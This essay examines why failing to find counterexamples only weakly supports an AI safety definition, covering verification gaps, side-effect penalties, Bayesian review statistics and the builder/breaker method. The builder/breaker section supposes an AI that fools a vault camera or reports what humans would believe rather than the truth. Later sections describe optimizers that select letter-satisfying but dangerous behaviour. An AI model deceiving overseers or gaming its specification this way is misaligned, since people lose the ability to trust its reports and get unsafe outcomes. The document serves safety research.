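# Why failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence that a safety definition is sound

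## Safety definitions and the search for counterexamples

A safety definition is a precise condition, usually mathematical, that is meant to pick out safe behaviour or safe systems. AI safety researchers write such definitions for properties first described in ordinary words, such as doing no needless damage or telling the truth. Once a property is defined mathematically, someone can try to prove that a system has it, but the proof doesn't show that the definition matches the ordinary words. Researchers usually test the match by looking for behaviour that meets the definition but is still dangerous. When they look hard and find none, someone has to decide how far to trust the definition.

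People want a proof because testing leaves gaps. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its faults, can miss serious ones. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Good test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. A million safe miles are some reason to trust a driverless car, but other drivers may treat it differently once they get used to it.

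Their alternative has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, their term for a safety definition. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. In the strongest version, the proof covers every input, including those no tester would have tried. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy takes a similar approach, which *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes as first finding conditions that would make an advanced AI safe, and then looking for algorithms that provably meet them.

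A proof of this sort shows that a system meets a definition, not that the definition captures what anyone meant. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes formalization, which chooses the definition, from verification, which proves that a program meets it, and validation, which assesses whether it captures the intended property. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants a program that sorts a list and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order.

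A second theorem could close the gap between the safety definition and the original requirement only if the requirement is also formal, so that one can try to prove them equivalent. For requirements in natural language, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) leaves final acceptance to human judgement, arguing that no computation can decide it.

Mathematicians make the same division. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four things that had to hold. Software could establish three: that the code compiled, that it proved the intended formal statement, and that the proof was valid. The communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had read the formal statement carefully,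 to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis.

Such reading matters even for short statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting computer-checked proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Its variables range over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a case from working software. AI agents wrote an encoding routine for FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme, that packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed every proof obligation, and only known-answer tests at the larger settings exposed the mistake.

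People turned to proof because searching a system for failures can miss some. But a proof shows only that the system meets a safety definition, so they still have to search for counterexamples to the definition, and that search can miss some too.

### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no one can list everything the robot could damage. The designer wants a general property, "no side effects". This is the informal desideratum, the property people want, stated in ordinary words.

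Suppose the designer defines the robot as having no side effects if every object ends up within 10 cm of where it would otherwise have been.

The rule is made up, but its shape is standard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review a family of proposals that penalise an AI for changing its environment. Most of them fit one formula:

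$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the baseline, the state that some default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced. The function $d$ measures how far the world has deviated from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. In the toy rule, the baseline is the room without the robot, the deviation is the distance each object has moved, and a hard limit of 10 cm replaces the penalty.

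If the robot drives into the vase and every piece lands within 10 cm of where the vase stood, the robot has met the definition. Any behaviour that meets a definition as written is letter-satisfying, whether or not it is safe. A letter-satisfying behaviour that violates the informal desideratum is a counterexample. A definition is sound if it has no counterexamples, so the 10 cm rule, which allows the robot to break the vase, is not sound.

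The designer repairs the definition by also requiring every object to end in the condition it would otherwise have been in. This rules out the smashed vase, but it still allows a robot to slide the vase 9 cm along the shelf and leave it with half its base over the edge. When the robot finishes, the vase is whole and within the limit, but it falls the next time someone slams a door.

Published definitions have gone through similar rounds. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the robot is penalized for departing from a baseline in which it never acted, and in which the vase therefore breaks, it can do best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting it back. Researchers fixed this by restarting the baseline at every step, so that the comparison is with doing nothing from the previous moment on.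 The robot then has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to undo harm it has set in motion. Suppose it opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will topple a vase. It is penalized when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

"Doing nothing" can also be a bad default. On a highway, a driving system that does nothing will probably crash the car, yet its deviation from this baseline is zero.

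### Too loose, too strict, or wrongly proved

In the smashed-vase case the definition admits bad behaviour. It is easy to confuse this with two other failures that need different remedies.

A definition can exclude good behaviour. The 10 cm rule forbids the robot from taking out the rubbish, which is a legitimate part of cleaning. Lindner and colleagues find the same problem in environments where small actions have large, chaotic consequences. Almost anything the AI does there takes the world far from the baseline, so under a heavy penalty it does nothing.

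*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), also aims to avoid an overly strict definition. They argue that an AI's performance isn't necessarily catastrophic when it falls below the baseline value, which is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the AI. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase has done worse than no robot, but that is hardly a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the expected value of a very simple course of events that is statistically independent of human preferences. If people have spent years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, the orthogonal value is roughly the value of surroundings that nobody arranged. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has dropped from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

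The remaining failure lies in the proof. The definition may be fine and the system may still violate it, because the argument contains an error or the checking software accepted something false. Xena mentions that Lean itself had a bug of this kind. Here the remedy is fairly well understood. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers ran the exported proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one. (A valid proof can also mislead if it rests on a false world model, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the model.)

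*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to write specifications for software repairs, addresses the first two failures in its instructions. A specification must never assert something that a correct repair would violate, and it must be strong enough that only a correct repair can satisfy it. In one episode, the auditors rejected a model's specification because it was too weak.

People usually notice when a definition is too strict, because the rubbish piles up and the owner complains. They may not notice that a definition is too loose until it permits some behaviour it should have ruled out. In the part of Amster and colleagues' benchmark written in Dafny, a language for verified programs, all 182 deliberately mismatched examples still passed verification. Checking a definition by reading it is also hard, because a reader who knows what the author meant tends to read that meaning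 into it. Amster and colleagues tried to remove that bias by having one AI model describe each specification without seeing the requirement, and a second compare the description with the requirement. Average accuracy was 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than with a single model that saw both the specification and the requirement and had the same guidance, but most of the gain came from fewer false alarms about good specifications. On the Lean examples, the two-step method caught 88.4% of the bad specifications, while the single model caught 95.9%.

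People may also not read the specification. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) predicts that specification review is the step that "will silently fail to happen" as machine-checked proofs become easy to produce, and recommends assigning the review to named people with time set aside for it.

### The builder and the breaker

Where people do review a definition, one procedure for it comes from Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, want to train an AI to report what it knows, including things its human overseers cannot see. In their running example an AI guards a diamond in a vault and might learn to fool the camera. They examine training strategies rather than definitions, but the procedure works just as well with a definition in the strategy's place. A "builder" and a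 "breaker" take turns, and one person can play both:

1. The builder proposes a definition. (Every object ends within 10 cm of where it would otherwise have been.)
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. (A vase stands in the robot's path.)
3. The builder says what ought to happen there. (The robot goes round it.)
4. The breaker describes something bad that could happen instead and would still meet the definition. (The robot smashes the vase and leaves the pieces.)
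5. The builder may answer that the story is implausible, and may press the breaker for details until it either holds together or falls apart.

If the builder wins that argument, the breaker goes back to step 2 and looks for another story. If the breaker wins, the builder goes back to step 1 with a repair or a new idea.

The breaker's story only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues let the breaker assume that an AI reasons much more tidily than any real one would, because the assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. They do require the bad outcome to be unambiguous, such as a smashed vase rather than a scratch that people might argue about.

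Builders win some of these arguments, at least for a while. In *My research methodology*, an essay on the same method, Christiano recounts a failure story about an AI that simulates the world in full physical detail. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer would have had to simulate itself. But a less extreme version avoided the contradiction, and Christiano went back to repairing the proposal.

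The diamond example shows how the rounds proceed. The builder first proposes training the AI on questions easy enough for people to answer with confidence, hoping that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to predict what a human viewer would *believe*, which gives the same answers throughout training. The builder then has one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the true answers. The breaker responds with an AI that reports whatever the most careful human could infer from the footage, which still misses any trick that depends on physics no human knows. The builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker answers that this teaching might take far more computing power than training the AI in the vault did, which would make it impractical.

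In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski regards this as more or less the ordinary method of philosophy. He sees it as more cooperative than combative, because the two roles guard against opposite errors. A commenter objects that the method discards too much. If every speculative danger counts against a proposal, researchers end up with strange ideas after dropping simple approaches that an experiment might have vindicated. Demski answers that the builder can make that sort of argument at step 5. This dispute is about rejecting good proposals, but the breaker can also fail to reject a bad one.

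The game ends, if it ends, when the breaker runs out of stories about how the definition could fail. Christiano does not expect a literal proof of safety and hopes at most for a persuasive case, backed by several years in which people tried and failed to tell a believable story of failure. Finding no counterexamples is weak evidence that a definition is sound, because the same thing would happen if the definition were unsound and its counterexamples had not occurred to the breaker. The definition can also be expected to survive every story told so far, because the builder has repaired it against each of them.

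The breaker is a person or group with limited time and ideas. If engineers then build the definition into a machine, an optimizer becomes a second searcher. An optimizer is any process, such as training, planning or an AI agent, that searches for behaviour scoring high on an objective. It can find a counterexample without looking for one. A robot that must obey the 10 cm rule and finish quickly will compare routes by how long they take, and the quickest may go through the vase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that every specification leaves something out, and that the omission becomes dangerous only when optimizing the specified criterion can select behaviour that violates the intent.

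The two searchers can differ greatly in search power, meaning how many candidates they can examine and how unusual those candidates can be. A reviewer of the 10 cm rule might think of a dozen things a robot could do to a vase. The AI in Christiano and colleagues' vault searches through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow.

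## How far a failed search should raise confidence

How much a failed search for counterexamples should raise confidence in a safety definition depends on how likely the reviewers were to miss a counterexample if one existed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relation.

Write $S$ for "the definition is sound" and $F$ for a failed search, which is a review that looked for counterexamples and found none. The theorem is simplest when stated in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

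$$\frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(\neg S \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of soundness before the review, and the fraction on the left is the odds after it. The one between them is the Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. A sound definition always survives review, because there is nothing to find, so $P(F \mid S) = 1$. An unsound definition survives only if the reviewers miss every counterexample. Let $d$, the detection probability, be the chance that a given review finds a counterexample if the definition has one. An unsound definition then survives with probability $1-d$, and the Bayes factor is

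$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

If $d$ is above zero, this factor is above 1, so a failed search is some evidence of soundness. The strength of that evidence depends only on $d$, so long hours and eminent reviewers matter only to the extent that they raise $d$.

Suppose researchers have written 100 candidate definitions and 10 of them are sound. A review with $d = 0.5$ catches 45 of the 90 unsound definitions, which leaves 10 sound definitions and 45 unsound ones, so 18% of the survivors are sound. With $d = 0.9$, only 9 unsound definitions survive, but the figure is still only 53% because so few definitions were sound to begin with.

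The formula assumes that nobody rejects a sound definition by mistake. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound definitions, the Bayes factor for a review with $d = 0.5$ falls from 2 to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. In the builder-breaker game, the builder can contest a bad counterexample, which should make such errors less common.

Elliott Sober applied the same reasoning to the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, uses his analysis to separate two readings of it. If the slogan means that failing to find something is no evidence at all that it doesn't exist, it is false. Never having seen a pink elephant is some evidence that there are none, because it is more likely if there are none. If the slogan means that failing to find something isn't enough to make anyone confident that it doesn't exist, it is often true. Confidence also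 depends on the prior probability that the thing doesn't exist and on the chance that the search would have found it if it did. Dellsén calls this chance sensitivity, and it is the same quantity as $d$. A high value of either can make up for a low value of the other. With a prior of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability that the thing doesn't exist rises to 0.71 after a failed search.

### Adding reviewers

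If one reviewer has a low $d$, adding more reviewers can help. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 0.3 probability of finding a counterexample to an unsound definition, and that they are independent, so one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that all ten miss is then $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028. On average, between two and three of the 90 unsound definitions survive, and about 80% of all surviving definitions are sound.

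Reviewers of the same definition are rarely independent, because they have often read the same papers and learned from the same examples. If every reviewer of the 10 cm rule pictures the room at the moment the robot stops, none of them will worry about the vase left with half its base over the edge of the shelf. A shared blind spot is a class of flaws that all the reviewers would miss for the same reason.

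Suppose 40% of the unsound definitions have flaws of this sort, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in any of the others. The average $d$ is still 0.3, because half of 60% is 30%. But ten reviewers let through all 36 definitions with flaws in the blind spot and almost none of the other 54, so about 22% of the survivors are sound.

| Reviewers who found nothing | Share of survivors that are sound, if reviewers are independent | Share that are sound, if 40% of flaws are in a shared blind spot |
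|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 22% |

Further reviewers hardly help, because the Bayes factor has a ceiling. If a fraction $b$ of flaws lies in the blind spot and each of $n$ reviewers finds any other flaw with probability $c$, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{b + (1-b)(1-c)^n}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches $1/b$, so with $b = 0.4$ it can never exceed 2.5. Raising confidence in a definition from 10% to 50% requires a factor of 9, which no number of reviewers can provide unless the blind spot holds less than a ninth of the flaws. Raising it from 10% to 90% requires a factor of 81, so the blind spot would have to hold less than about 1.2% of them.

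Reviewers in both of the table's groups find 30% of flaws on average, so testing them individually can't distinguish the groups. Experiments that measure detection rates therefore can't show how much a large panel is worth unless they also record whether reviewers miss the *same* flaws. One reviewer who thinks differently can be worth more than many who think alike. If an eleventh reviewer could find half the flaws in the blind spot, a failed search by that reviewer would raise the share of surviving definitions that are sound from 22% to 36%.

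### What a repair changes

So far the definitions have stayed fixed during review. A definition that its builder has repaired many times may have passed a long list of tests, but most of those tests provide no evidence that it is sound.

Suppose the designer repairs the 10 cm rule again, this time forbidding the robot to leave anything unstable, so that the rule handles both the smashed vase and the vase on the edge. Because the designer wrote the repaired rule to handle those two cases, it would pass them whether it was sound or not, so for those tests $d$ is zero and the Bayes factor is 1. Confidence in the repaired rule should rise only if new attempts to break it fail.

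The repair itself can still raise the probability that the definition is sound. The old version had a known counterexample, so its probability of being sound was zero, but the new version might be sound. Its prior probability should reflect how similar repairs have turned out, so a designer whose last two versions failed has little reason to set it high.

A repair can also break cases that the old definition handled well, so earlier failed searches don't fully carry over. Restarting the baseline at every step fixed the conveyor-belt problem but left the robot with no reason to close the door it had opened. The old baseline gave it one, because a toppled vase counted as a departure from the world in which the robot never acted. Anyone who had tried the open-door story on the old definition and found nothing wrong would have needed to try it again. "New attempts" should therefore include old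 stories that the previous version passed.

Repeated rounds also make the same reviewers less useful, because the flaws that remain are increasingly ones they can't see. In the blind-spot example, the first reviewer has an average $d$ of 0.3. After ten reviewers have found nothing, nearly every unsound definition left has its flaw in the blind spot, so an eleventh reviewer of the same kind has less than a one in a thousand chance of catching one. Simply counting reviews misses this decline because it gives the eleventh the same weight as the first.

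### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists sometimes rely on failed searches for alternatives because experiments are out of reach. The characteristic effects of string theory lie many orders of magnitude beyond present technology, so some of its supporters argue for it on the grounds that nobody has found a workable alternative. Particle physicists reasoned the same way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s on. They expected to find some version of it at the Large Hadron Collider because no other approach seemed able to account for the data, though they didn't especially trust any one version.

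Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for alternatives can support a theory. They call a theory empirically adequate if it agrees with all observations, past and future. String theory, for example, doesn't predict what physicists will think of, so a failed search can't bear directly on its adequacy. The proof links the two through the number of alternatives that exist, known or unknown. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail. Scientists are also more likely to have found an adequate theory, since they have no perfectly reliable way to pick it out from others that fit the same data. A failed search therefore makes it more likely that there are few alternatives, and so more likely that the theory is adequate.

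Let $T$ be the claim that the theory is adequate, and let $y_k$ be the probability that it has exactly $k$ alternatives. Let $t_k$ be the probability of $T$ given $k$ alternatives. The problem may also be more or less difficult, so let $q_j$ be the probability of difficulty level $j$, and $f_{kj}$ the chance that the search fails given $k$ alternatives and that difficulty. The proof comes down to one equation:

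$$P(T,F) - P(T)P(F) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sum_{i \neq k} q_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj})$$

The failed search supports the theory if the left side is positive. Dawid and colleagues assume that extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate and never make a search more likely to fail. The two brackets then never have opposite signs, so no term in the sum is negative, and a further assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. They also assume that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and that the failed search bears on the theory only through that number. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, unless someone is certain that there are.

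This applies to safety definitions if we replace "alternatives" with "counterexamples" and "the theory is adequate" with "the definition is sound". Then $t_0$ is 1 and every other $t_k$ is 0, because a definition with even one counterexample is unsound. $f_{0j}$ is also 1, because a search for counterexamples that don't exist always fails. The sum reduces to $P(S)\,P(\neg S)\,d$, which is positive whenever $d$ is, provided the prior is neither 0 nor 1, and goes to zero as $d$ does. The sceptic who is certain of infinitely many alternatives becomes someone who is certain that every definition has a counterexample. No evidence can change that person's mind, because their prior odds of soundness are zero and stay zero when multiplied by any Bayes factor.

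For scientific theories, the argument depends on the assumption that a theory's chances are linked to how many alternatives it has. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, asks why a hypothesis should be less probable with a million rivals than with a hundred. Scientists don't pick hypotheses at random, and treating all rivals as equally likely would need its own justification. van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample in which ten hypotheses start out equally likely and five of them imply some background claim. Ruling out one of those five makes the background claim less likely, which is supposed to lower the probability of the other four. But ordinary updating already accounts for this, so van Basshuysen in effect counts it twice and ends with probabilities that add up to slightly more than 1. Why the number of rivals should matter is still a fair question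 for physics, but it doesn't arise for safety definitions, where soundness just means having no counterexamples.

The assumption about difficulty is more doubtful for safety definitions, because a long, heavily patched definition may well have fewer counterexamples than a short one, and they may be harder to find. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it.

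Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and that it may support this conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose that half of the 100 definitions are easy to review, with $d = 0.9$, half are hard to review, with $d = 0.1$, and nobody can tell which are which. Each half contains 5 sound definitions. After one review of each definition, 9.5 easy ones and 45.5 hard ones survive on average. The odds that a survivor is sound have doubled, but the odds that it is hard to review have risen almost fivefold.

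Not knowing $d$ therefore limits how much a second review adds, much as a blind spot would. A second review by equally good reviewers would raise the share of surviving definitions that are sound to 21%. If $d$ were 0.5 for every definition, two reviews would raise it to 31%.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, similarly objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible support. For a safety definition, a review with $d = 0.01$ would satisfy the theorem but raise a prior of 10% only to 10.1%. Menon argues that a significant effect requires implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful research field.

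How far a failed search should raise confidence then depends largely on whether the field is successful. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid presents the No Alternatives Argument alongside two others. One is based on how often similar theories in the field have succeeded, and the other on unexpected explanatory success, where a theory built to solve one problem turns out to explain something else. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes a later paper in which De Baerdemaeker and Dawid hold that significant support requires at least two of the three arguments.

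Safety definitions have little track record. Physicists could point to earlier theories that experiments had confirmed, but a safety researcher would need a set of earlier definitions known to be sound, and for most informal desiderata nobody has one. Dawid and colleagues see the same difficulty in philosophy, where a failed search can support a theory in principle, but nobody can say how much without a record of empirical tests.

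Unexpected success is easier to find. If a designer writes a definition with vases in mind and it also gives the right answer about doors, the designer didn't build that answer in. Dawid and colleagues, discussing a field's record, note that correct predictions are notoriously harder to achieve than a fit to existing data. A definition that handles new cases without repair has achieved something like a correct prediction. How much this raises the chance that the definition is sound still depends on whether an unsound one would have failed on those cases.

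### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that scientists are good at finding alternatives to their theories. His *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the worry back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that for any hypothesis that fits the known facts there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem later contrasted physics with geometry, where disproving one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. In physics, ruling out the theory that light is a stream of particles doesn't prove that it is a wave, because it might be something nobody has imagined.

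Stanford argues for this possibility by induction from history. Aristotelian mechanics gave way to Cartesian, then to Newtonian, then to today's. Each time, the evidence available when the older theory was accepted also supported the later one, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that current theories probably have unconceived rivals too. In the terms used here, $d$ was low in the past, and there is no good reason to think it is higher now. The argument depends on today's searchers being similar to those of the past.

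Some philosophers reply that the mere possibility of a rival explanation isn't enough reason to doubt a good theory. "Give us a rival explanation", Philip Kitcher writes in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, and then scientists can consider whether it is serious. This is reasonable for a theory that has a high prior because its predictions have succeeded for years. A safety definition that nobody has used yet has no such record. If its author asks for a counterexample and nobody gives one, the odds that the definition is sound should rise only by the Bayes factor.

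Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses a different criticism, that science as a whole can conceive of an alternative that individual scientists miss. Ruhmkorff finds two replies to this criticism inadequate. Whether a group outperforms its members depends on how often they miss the same alternatives, so the shared blind spot matters here too. Stanford's main example suggests that this overlap can be large. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity, and each apparently failed to think of the theory that would replace their own.

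Dellsén disputes the assumption that searchers haven't changed, and lists four signs of a high $d$: a subject that people find easy to think about, scientists willing to entertain other approaches, a large and skilled community, and a long search. Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed in 1818 that light is a wave in a material medium, the ether, and 37 years passed before James Clerk Maxwell put forward a rival account of that medium. The photon theory of light dates from 1905, and many more physicists with better training have had over a century to find a rival. The subject is the same, and there is no sign that physicists have become more dogmatic. So the fate of Fresnel's theory is fairly weak evidence about the photon theory.

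By the same signs, most safety definitions look more like Fresnel's theory. Few people have reviewed any one of them, usually briefly. Even the several years of failed attempts that Christiano hopes for would be short compared with Fresnel's 37. Safety definitions are also hard to review, since reviewers may have to imagine strategies that no human would think of. The field may be more open to other views than physics, because the breaker's whole job is to disagree. The breaker's task is also smaller in one respect, because a single counterexample, such as a story about a vase, is enough to refute a safety definition, while overturning Fresnel took a new theory of light.

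Dellsén concedes that Newtonian mechanics did well by these signs. A fairly large community had accepted it for a long time, yet it turned out to have rivals in Einstein's theories of relativity. Dellsén answers that such cases seem to be rare and that a high $d$ was never meant to be a guarantee. This failure was tolerable in physics because engineers can still design bridges with Newton's laws, which differ noticeably from Einstein's theories only in conditions that bridges never meet. A safety definition with an undiscovered flaw may be just as serviceable until something pushes a system towards the flaw, as an optimizer may do.

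## Why an optimizer can find what reviewers did not

Clean tests can put a real limit on risk, provided they are a random sample of the cases that matter. Suppose a robot breaks something in a fraction $p$ of its runs, each independent of the others. It then gets through $n$ runs without an accident with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so large that this probability falls below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and statisticians conventionally rule such values out. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

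$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule. If none of 1,500 patients reacts badly to a drug, the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500 with the same confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule, but warns against assuming that a drug never causes an effect because no cases were found. It suggests asking how thoroughly anyone looked.

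The rule works well for ordinary risks but demands far too much testing for very rare ones. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to justify such a figure for software. Suppose an observer starts with practically no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is then

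$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more or less has to believe before testing that the program will run for a million hours without failure.

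Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a system that may fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies the wait is still 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli took failure data from a small experimental program and extended the trend until the program would be reliable enough. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the bugs that rarely cause failures. In data from some large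 systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Even these modest bounds depend on testing the software under the conditions in which people will use it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. An optimizer creates a worse mismatch because it chooses its cases. If a robot has made 1,000 clean runs along random routes, the bound of 0.3% applies to its next random route, but not to a route that a planner picked from thousands for being the fastest.

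### Finding a behaviour and choosing it

Suppose one in a million of the behaviours a definition allows is dangerous. A tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting a dangerous one, so a clean result gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.001 in favour of the definition being sound. A searcher who tries ten million has a better than 99.99% chance of hitting one.

An optimizer that finds a dangerous behaviour won't necessarily choose it, because it examines many candidates and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose one candidate in a million is dangerous. If dangerous candidates score no better than the rest, the chosen one will be dangerous one time in a million, however many the optimizer examines. More search power makes a dangerous choice more likely only if dangerous behaviours tend to score higher, as when the score rewards speed and the quickest path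 across a room breaks a vase.

The table gives the chance that the winner is dangerous under three assumptions about scores. The third column assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous behaviours follow bell curves of equal width, with the dangerous curve centred two standard deviations higher.

| Candidates examined | Dangerous behaviours score like the rest | They score two standard deviations higher on average | They outscore all the others |
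|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.6% | over 99.99% |

Even with the weaker link, the best of ten million candidates is about 6,000 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one. Such links are common because being careful usually lowers performance. A robot takes longer if it steers well clear of the vase or stops to check whether a door is open. Trained agents do find ways to score well that their designers never intended.

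Reviewers can do little to make up for this by searching much harder than anyone else, as Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, showed with an imaginary contest. Suppose Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, which is enough to find about one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year, 10,000 times as much as Paddy. In Anderson's account, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them.

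Those figures are ten times too kind to Brian. Ten million hours is 1% of a billion, so Brian should find about 10,000 bugs and have only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. (The contest also treats every bug as equally hard to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*, work out the more complicated statistics.)

Publishing the design doesn't obviously help Brian. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) describes a theorem that, under the standard assumptions about how reliability grows, openness helps attackers and defenders equally in finding vulnerabilities.

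Paddy has the advantage because there are many bugs and he needs only one, while Brian has to find them all. If Windows had a single bug, Paddy would have a one in a million chance of finding it in a year, and Brian would be 10,000 times as likely to find it first. A short safety definition may well have few separate flaws, which would make this part of the argument weaker than it is for Windows. But Paddy tests at random, like Brian. An optimizer whose score improves as it gets closer to a flaw can find it in far fewer tries, even if it is the only one.

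### Too many behaviours to list

In a very small world, a tester can check every simple policy, meaning one that assigns a single action to each state. If a robot has 10 possible states and four possible actions in each, such as moving north, south, east or west, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, simple policies, and an ordinary computer can check them all. With 100 states there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$. A computer that had checked a billion policies a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{27}$. There are even more policies if actions can also depend on what happened earlier.

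An optimizer can find the best policy without checking each one. A standard planning method gives each state a rough value, finds the action that leads to the best result from there, updates the values and repeats until they settle. Each pass through the 100-state world covers 400 state-action pairs, and the method ends with the best of all $10^{60}$ policies. A reviewer thinking up behaviours one at a time might consider a few dozen in an afternoon.

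Philosophers use similarly small samples to test definitions of what it is for one event to cause another. They try a definition on short stories, such as one about two children who throw stones at the same bottle. If it gives the intuitive answer each time, they keep it until someone thinks of a story in which it fails. Clark Glymour and co-authors, in *Actual causation: a stone soup essay*, object that these stories are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that cases with more causes bring new puzzles.

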